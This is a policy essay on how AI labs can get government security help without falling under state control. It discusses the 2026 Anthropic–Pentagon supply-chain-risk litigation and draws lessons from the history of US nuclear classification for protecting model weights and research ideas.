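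CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, says the majority reasoned that to "manipulate" can simply mean to operate or control something skilfully. Under that reading, a company can be a risk without a hostile motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

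Under the majority's reading, "security" means something quite different from protection against unauthorised changes. Anthropic had told the Pentagon about its restrictions, so they weren't a secret loyalty or a backdoor. If a developer's open choices about what its model will refuse can count as a supply chain risk, so can much ordinary safety training. An agency would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available, but the appeals court was willing to defer to the Pentagon on national security.

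The Pentagon did have a real concern, because a commander who relies on an AI needs to know that it will work. A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic had suggested calling the company in real time to ask for an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer replied at the appeal hearing that the government could simply not buy the model. That seems right, and the California court also accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. But the attempt to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic needed a better justification. Anthropic warned of losses in the hundreds of millions or billions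 of dollars, possibly far more than the contract was worth, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The appeals ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

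The dispute shows that officials can use security as a reason to punish a lab for limiting what its models do, but not that protecting weights leads to state control. The Pentagon had power over Anthropic because it was a customer of Anthropic and of many other companies that use Claude. It would have had the same power if Anthropic's weights had been unprotected. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts but kept its two restrictions, and the government did not take over the models.

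But the company could bear the consequences of refusing. If government guards had protected its data centres and its researchers had needed clearances to work there, Hegseth could have threatened to stop its research as well as its sales. A lab that depended more on the government might therefore find it harder to refuse.

### Help without direction

The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic, the Pentagon's AI office gave the company a contract, and the defense secretary then declared it a risk. An obvious precaution is to separate these roles, so that the department buying a model doesn't also control the security help the model's developer needs.

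Published standards create the least dependence on the government. Anyone can follow the draft SL5 standard without an official's permission, and a competent auditor could check the result. But a standard can't vet an employee or reveal what Chinese intelligence is planning, and a government won't publish its best defensive methods if attackers could learn from them.

Shared threat data fills part of that gap. The September 2026 advisory on distillation by Chinese firms was public, so any developer could use it without taking on any obligation to the government. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also proposed a centre for sharing information about threats to AI. More specific warnings may expose a source, so agencies will give them only to people with clearances. A lab could limit its dependence on the government by seeking clearances for a small security team but not for its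 researchers.

Civilian oversight is useful when labs need help that requires legal powers. For example, a civilian agency could run background checks under published criteria, give reasons for a refusal and let an independent panel hear appeals. It would have no contract to use as a bargaining tool. But it would still be part of the government, and a president could pressure it.

An earlier attempt at civilian oversight was fairly successful but fragile. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read senior American officials' email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and private experts, investigated and publicly called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The board had no power to run the company or choose its products. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members.

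These arrangements could probably give labs most of the help they need to reach SL4. They are less likely to be enough for SL5, which may require the government to vet many of the people who work on the models.

### Would a theft trigger a takeover?

Weak security might also bring in the state. Aschenbrenner expects the discovery that China has infiltrated the labs to be a major trigger for a government project. He also argues that labs will suffer less if they improve their security early than if they wait for a sudden crackdown.

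Suppose a poorly secured lab has a 60% chance of having an important model stolen, and officials discover half of such thefts. A well-secured lab has only a 10% chance of theft, but a 15% chance that the government help it accepts leads to state control. Strong security then makes state control less likely only if a discovered theft has more than about a 58% chance of triggering it. If better rules cut the risk from accepting help to 5%, that threshold falls to about 20%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the answer depends on the terms of the help. Help with fewer conditions might, however, protect the lab less well.

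Nobody knows how a government would react to the theft of a model that could transform warfare. After the Microsoft hack, the government investigated the company but kept buying from it, and no known break-in at an AI lab has led to a government takeover. A theft known only to intelligence agencies would cause no public outcry, and officials could choose when to reveal it.

A model's abilities may be more likely than a theft to trigger state intervention. When the government blocked Mythos 5 in June 2026, nobody had reported that its weights were stolen. If officials intervene because a model is powerful, they will do so whether or not the lab is secure. A lab with good security of its own could then bargain from a stronger position, since officials couldn't justify a takeover as necessary to protect its models from China.

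## What did nuclear classification protect, and what did it cost?

The United States has tried before to protect a dangerous new technology by involving the government in research laboratories. Its system of nuclear secrecy dates from the Second World War and is still in force, and enough of its records are now public to compare its benefits with its harms. The main history is *Restricted Data* (2021) by Alex Wellerstein. He told D'Agostino (2021) that he had not wanted a security clearance for his research because he saw no value in knowing things he couldn't share.

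### Secret from birth

Nuclear secrecy began with physicists such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who had fled fascist Europe and soon lost control of the system they had started, according to *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a set of reviews of Wellerstein's book. When researchers in California discovered plutonium in December 1940, they sent two letters about it to a physics journal, but the details did not appear until after the war, according to Bernstein in *Secrets*.

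General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, made secrecy systematic through compartmentalization, secrecy oaths, codenames, background checks and deliberate misinformation. Compartmentalization could be dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant didn't know what their material was for, and were storing it in ways that could have started a chain reaction. Scientists from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had to insist that the plant's staff learn enough physics to store it safely.

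The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946, created a legal category called Restricted Data (Department of Energy, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List*). The category covered nearly all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and generating power from that material. While other government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, or "born classified" (National Research Council, *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification*, 1995). On a strict reading, a physicist who thought of a better bomb at home could not legally have published the idea.

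A few people working quickly can set secrecy rules that last for generations. Wellerstein thinks that about three people drafted the Atomic Energy Act's Restricted Data clause, and that guidelines from about seven people shaped the whole classification system. The government did not fundamentally review its policy on nuclear weapons information for more than 45 years, according to the Department of Energy's *Classification Policy Study* (1993). A rule published in the Federal Register (2018) is still based on the act's 1954 version.

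### What the secrets were worth

Wartime classification was mainly meant to keep Germany from learning about the bomb. Germany never built one, but Wellerstein warns in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) that this is not strong evidence that the secrecy worked. The Germans may have had reports but not believed them or not passed them to the right people.

The best evidence for secrecy concerns a single measurement. In 1940 Fermi found that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, so a reactor could use it. Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, so the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. At least one German physicist suspected impurities, and Germany never committed the money and industry that a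 bomb required. Still, Fermi's result was short and easy to hide, and it could have helped Germany avoid rejecting graphite.

The secrecy was also a clue that weapons work was under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that the scientists were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

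The Soviet Union learned far more from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, first told the Soviets that a bomb was possible in principle and that Britain had begun work on one, according to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*. He also gave them the critical mass of a uranium bomb and his own work on separating uranium isotopes. At Los Alamos, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, brought him into discussions of every part of the project. These discussions helped the scientists solve problems quickly, but they also let Fuchs learn more than most of his colleagues about work across the project's compartments.

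Theodore Hall, the physicist who feared an American monopoly, was 19 when he told the Soviets about implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze plutonium until it detonates. *Oscar Seborer*, an article from Los Alamos, lists David Greenglass as a third wartime spy there, and historians have since identified Seborer as a fourth. Groves's system failed to keep the project's central secrets from the country that became the United States' main rival.

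The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, just over four years after the first American test. Historians credit espionage with saving it one to two years, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account on the website of a company that sells fighter jet flights. This estimate is counterfactual, so nobody can test it directly. According to the same account, shortly before the test the CIA still thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, nearly four years too late. If the historians' estimate is right, espionage explains only a quarter to a half of that error, and American officials had mostly underestimated what the Soviet Union could do by itself.

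A year or two can still matter. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in early 1950, and some historians think that having the bomb made him bolder. If so, the theft did harm by giving the Soviets the bomb sooner, even though they would have built one anyway.

### Materials or ideas?

The Soviet Union could not build a bomb just by following the spies' reports. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that Soviet scientists used Fuchs's information to coordinate their own research, check their results and set a goal to work towards. The historian Michael Gordin, whom Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues quote, points out that even the washers, solder and epoxies differed between the two countries. Soviet engineers had to measure the properties of their own materials even when they had full American details.

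The US government relied on this gap between knowing and building when it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project, days after the attack on Nagasaki. The report covered basic physics and administration at length but included little of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. Soviet bomb designers read it, and it was available in Russian by late 1946, but it left out much of what they most needed.

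Wellerstein argues that access to written information rarely decides which countries get nuclear weapons, and that politics, cost, resources, treaties, allies and sabotage explain more. An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the United States in the 1960s supports this. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Within about three years they had produced a credible design, but they could not have built it because they had no plutonium.

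The strongest counterexample is Pakistan. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers from a uranium enrichment company's work in the Netherlands. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its weapons, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. American officials had seen the danger and pressed the Netherlands and West Germany to restrict such information. Weapons material was still the main obstacle, but the stolen information helped Pakistan produce it. Information about how to make the scarce material may therefore deserve more protection than information about the weapon itself.

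Wellerstein accepts that secrecy might slow a country down and allow more time for diplomacy. He thinks this argument is reasonable but has little evidence for it, and he doubts that it justifies a secrecy system as large as the American one.

### Secrets kept from Americans

The clearest abuse concerned medical experiments. By early 1947 doctors working on the atomic programme had injected plutonium into 17 people, mostly hospital patients, to learn how the body retained it. In 1995 a presidential inquiry, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), reconstructed how officials hid this work. In December 1946 a medical official recommended releasing a report on two of the patients, because the rules already allowed it. The new Atomic Energy Commission refused two months later. Its declassification officer feared a "devastating lawsuit" and the publicity that would follow.

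On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood turned this fear into a general instruction, which ACHRE also found. He told officials to stamp as secret any paper on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", as quoted in the Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). That July, a laboratory again asked to release the plutonium reports, saying its medical directors saw no harm to the national interest, but the commission still refused.

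A well-meant reform made this worse. In 1947 the commission's general manager required that future experiments offer the patient some hope of benefit and have written evidence of consent. He applied the same test to past work, so officials could release only the secret experiments that met it, and the least defensible ones stayed secret. A 1950 report on the injections became the basis for plutonium safety procedures, but the public had no access to it until 1971.

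ACHRE found that some of the secrecy was justified, and that leading medical officials had understood its drawbacks and wanted to limit them. But these officials told the public that secrecy served only national security, while privately citing lawsuits and public relations as reasons for it. The committee judged that the secrecy and later dishonesty probably did more damage than the radiation did physically, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). The reports on injected patients would have failed the simplest test of whether secrecy is protection or a pretext, because nothing in them would have helped a foreign power build a bomb.

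### The hydrogen bomb and the break with Britain

On January 31, 1950, Truman ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. Very few people had taken part in the decision. The commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, had opposed a crash programme in a secret report. Truman relied on a committee made up of the secretaries of state and defense and the commission's chairman. Nobody yet knew how to build the weapon, and the design its supporters then had in mind later proved unworkable.

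It isn't clear that a public debate would have changed the decision. Once Americans learned that a hydrogen bomb was possible, they wanted to stay ahead, and Wellerstein thinks Truman could hardly have refused. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that campaigned against secrecy, chose not to publish details of the weapon in the 1950s for fear of encouraging an arms race. The harm from secrecy is easier to see in the decades that followed. The American stockpile passed 31,000 warheads in 1967, and Wellerstein believes that secrecy contributed to its size by discouraging people from discussing nuclear policy at all.

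The case also shows how a government can react to discovering a theft. Fuchs signed a confession four days before Truman's order, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). How much this affected the order is uncertain, but the Fuchs case did influence a second directive on the project. Fuchs had attended a Los Alamos conference on the hydrogen bomb in 1946, so the Americans had reason to fear that the Soviet Union had their ideas. They responded by racing harder, which is evidence against the hope that leaks discourage a race between states.

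Secrecy also damaged the alliance with Britain. British scientists had helped start the Manhattan Project and had worked at Los Alamos, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 to share the results. The 1946 act ended nearly all of that cooperation. Its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later said he hadn't known about the wartime agreement, which was itself secret. Britain then had to repeat work it had already contributed to. It decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. The two countries resumed full cooperation in 1958. The act also failed to stop Fuchs, who had given the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, from passing them more information from Britain between 1947 and 1949.

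### The Progressive case

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* prepared an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, was a journalist and activist with little training in physics. He had interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had worked out the key idea with Stanislaw Ulam in 1951. Morland's drawings depicted Teller and Ulam's design fairly accurately, according to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021).

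The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, even though Morland had never had access to a secret document. A federal judge blocked publication in March. Six months later, a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared.

The government had to tell a court that Morland was broadly right in order to stop him, so anyone following the case learned which amateur account of the hydrogen bomb to believe. According to the National Research Council's 1995 review, declassification poses the same difficulty, because official confirmation helps people who can't judge published material for themselves, even though experts may already recognise what is true in it. Reviewers of Wellerstein's book say that officials often acted from a position of weakness, because they feared that the courts might strike down the whole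 system.

### Does secrecy weaken institutions?

Each of these cases could be an isolated mistake. Kantrowitz (1989), in "The Weapon of Openness", argues that such mistakes multiply the longer an institution works in secret. Arthur Kantrowitz was an engineer who had run a large research laboratory, and he was writing about military technology in a long peacetime rivalry. He accepted that some secrets, such as the positions of submarines, clearly add to a country's strength. His argument runs as follows:

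1. Large technical advances come from trying unexpected ideas and eliminating errors.
2. Some errors are "cherished", meaning that powerful people would lose money or prestige if anyone corrected them.
3. In open research, outsiders can expose a cherished error. In a secret project the dispute becomes a political battle that the powerful usually win.
4. People notice that secrecy can also hide waste and failure, and that those who use it this way get away with it. The habit spreads.
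5. A secret institution therefore gets worse over time, while its open competitors keep correcting themselves.

Kantrowitz accounts for the Manhattan Project, which looks like an obvious counterexample, by arguing that secrecy can work well for a few years. A new organisation formed in an emergency brings in people with the habits of open science, and these habits take time to decay. He thought the United States would have done much worse in the war if it had started with an old and corrupted secrecy system.

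Codebreaking agencies are a harder test of whether secret organizations can keep innovating, because they were decades old. By 1974 the US National Security Agency, founded in 1952, knew a powerful method of attacking ciphers that academics published only around 1990. Its British counterpart invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, a few years before university researchers did. Both agencies could clearly still innovate, but the British one made little use of its invention, while the version university researchers published became the basis of secure communication on the internet.

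Joseph and Poznansky (2024) go further in *Secret Innovation* and argue that secrecy makes some inventions possible. In their model, a researcher wants to test a risky idea and a manager decides whether to use it. Whoever approves a controversial step takes the full political damage from it, and the other takes a smaller share. In an example with invented numbers, a trial does 5 units of political damage and has a 20% chance of showing that the idea works. A working idea is worth 30 units to each of them, and deploying it does 10 units of damage. Whoever didn't approve a step takes a fifth of its damage.

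- If the manager has to approve the trial, the expected gain is 0.2 × (30 − 10) − 5 = −1, so the manager refuses.
- If the researcher can run the trial secretly, the researcher expects 0.2 × (30 − 2) − 5 = 0.6 and goes ahead.
- The manager, who now bears only a fifth of the trial's cost, expects 0.2 × (30 − 10) − 1 = 3.

In the model, the manager gains by not asking. Joseph and Poznansky apply it to CORONA, the first American spy satellite. CORONA began as an Air Force project in which nobody could build even a mock-up without the secretary's approval, and he would not approve serious development. Its supporters had it publicly cancelled as a cover story and restarted it under the CIA. Secrecy was not the only reason the project went ahead, because the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also changed officials' minds.

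The same mechanism produced MKULTRA, the CIA's search for mind control. Its researchers secretly gave people LSD without their consent. The agency's director set aside $300,000 without normal financial controls and avoided learning the details. After nearly a decade, the lead scientist concluded that the techniques were too unpredictable to be useful.

This evidence doesn't show that secret institutions generally decay, and the record is biased because agencies like to reveal old successes and can destroy the records of failures, as the CIA did with many MKULTRA files. But Kantrowitz seems right that secrecy protects mistakes from correction. For an AI lab, the worrying case is a mistaken belief about safety that its staff are attached to. A secret team that wrongly thinks its model is trustworthy may get no warning, unlike a secret codebreaking team, which finds out it was wrong about a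 cipher when its attack fails.

### High fences around narrow areas

By the 1990s, even people who worked with nuclear secrets thought too much nuclear information was secret. Congress set up a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan to study secrecy across the government. The commission reported in 1997 that about three million officials and contractors could classify information in some way, and that agencies still held some 1.5 billion pages of secret records more than 25 years old.

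The commission described secrecy as a form of regulation whose rules citizens cannot see. It wanted a law to govern classification and a ten-year limit on most secrets, unless an agency showed why it needed longer. It also argued that officials who see trivial things marked secret stop respecting the mark, so over-classification puts the important secrets at risk. Moynihan thought secrecy had misled the government itself. He argued that the army never told Truman about the codebreaking that exposed Fuchs, though some historians doubt this. Protecting classified documents also cost $5.5 billion in 2001, according to an official figure cited in Galison's *Removing Knowledge* (2004).

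The National Research Council had given the Department of Energy similar advice in 1995. It recommended "high fences around narrow areas", which meant very strict security for a few sharply defined subjects and little or none for the rest. Its summary of recommendations, in the National Research Council's closing chapter, includes these:

- Officials who want to keep a subject secret should have to justify it.
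- They should classify information only if the benefits clearly outweigh the costs, including the cost to public debate.
- Every secret document should have a date for reviewing it.
- Authors should separate the secret parts of a document so that others can read the rest.
- An outside board, whose members hold clearances, should advise on what to protect.

Security can be stricter when it covers fewer subjects, because it costs less to staff and annoys fewer people. A guard can be thorough when checking 20 people a day, but will wave most people through if there are 2,000. However, somebody has to know in advance which subjects to protect, and the graphite measurement would have looked like a minor technical detail to most officials in 1940. Wellerstein also points out why secrecy tends to spread to more subjects. Releasing any one fact brings a small benefit, while the worst imaginable consequence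 is terrible and nobody can take the fact back. Each refusal to release a fact is therefore reasonable, even though the refusals together produce a system that almost nobody thinks is sensible.

### Weights, ideas and warheads

AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect weights and ideas differently.

| | Nuclear weapon designs | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What else a thief needs | Plutonium or enriched uranium, and an industry | Chips and engineers to run the model | Chips, data and engineers to train a model |
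| Is the stolen information the technology itself? | No | Yes | No |
| Who controls it | The government | Usually a company | A company, and anyone who remembers the idea |
| Commercial use | Very little | The company sells access | The ideas improve its products |
| How long it stays valuable | Decades | Often months | Months to years |

Wellerstein's claim that written information is rarely enough applies well to ideas. A stolen training method, like Fuchs's reports, helps people who already have the skill and equipment to use it. The claim applies poorly to model weights, which are nearly in the same position as computer viruses. Wellerstein makes an exception for viruses because their code is the finished technology. Running a model still requires chips, which limit access somewhat as plutonium did, but chips are easier to obtain because anyone can rent a modest number of them.

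For security purposes, model weights are more like plutonium than like a bomb design. Governments guard plutonium, measure it and restrict who can touch it, and they can do this without hiding that they have it. The harms described above came from withholding reports, decisions and ideas, not from guarding plutonium. The nuclear record therefore gives little reason to oppose strong protection of weights, but good reason to be careful about extending it to everything a lab knows.

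Treating a category of AI ideas as secret from birth would probably repeat the trouble over Morland's article on a much larger scale. Thousands of researchers outside the labs could reach a protected idea independently, and officials would have to confirm its importance to suppress it. It would be better for a lab to strictly protect a few ideas that give a large advantage, such as a way to automate AI research, and leave the rest to its ordinary limits on publication.

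AI secrets lose their value quickly, which makes the harms of secrecy easier to limit. A bomb design from 1945 would still destroy a city, so officials can always find a reason to keep it secret. Most training methods from 2023 no longer give anyone much of an advantage, so a lab could let secrecy expire after months instead of decades. But the one or two years that espionage may have saved the Soviet Union would be an enormous gain in AI, where rivals usually match a released model within three to eight months.

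Companies wanted the government's nuclear secrets made public, and the National Research Council notes that the government released much of its information on civilian reactors and nuclear fuel largely so that industry could use it. In AI, the leading companies own the secrets and profit from keeping them, so there is less commercial pressure for release.

Private ownership also makes later correction harder. American law requires the government to preserve its secret papers and lets the public request them. Investigators found Haywood's instruction 47 years after he wrote it because somebody had kept it in a file. A private company has no general duty to preserve a memo about why it withheld a safety result, and the public has no general right to ask for it. A lab that wants outsiders to trust its secrecy could record each decision to withhold research, with the reason and an expiry date,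 and deposit the record with someone who can't be told to delete it.
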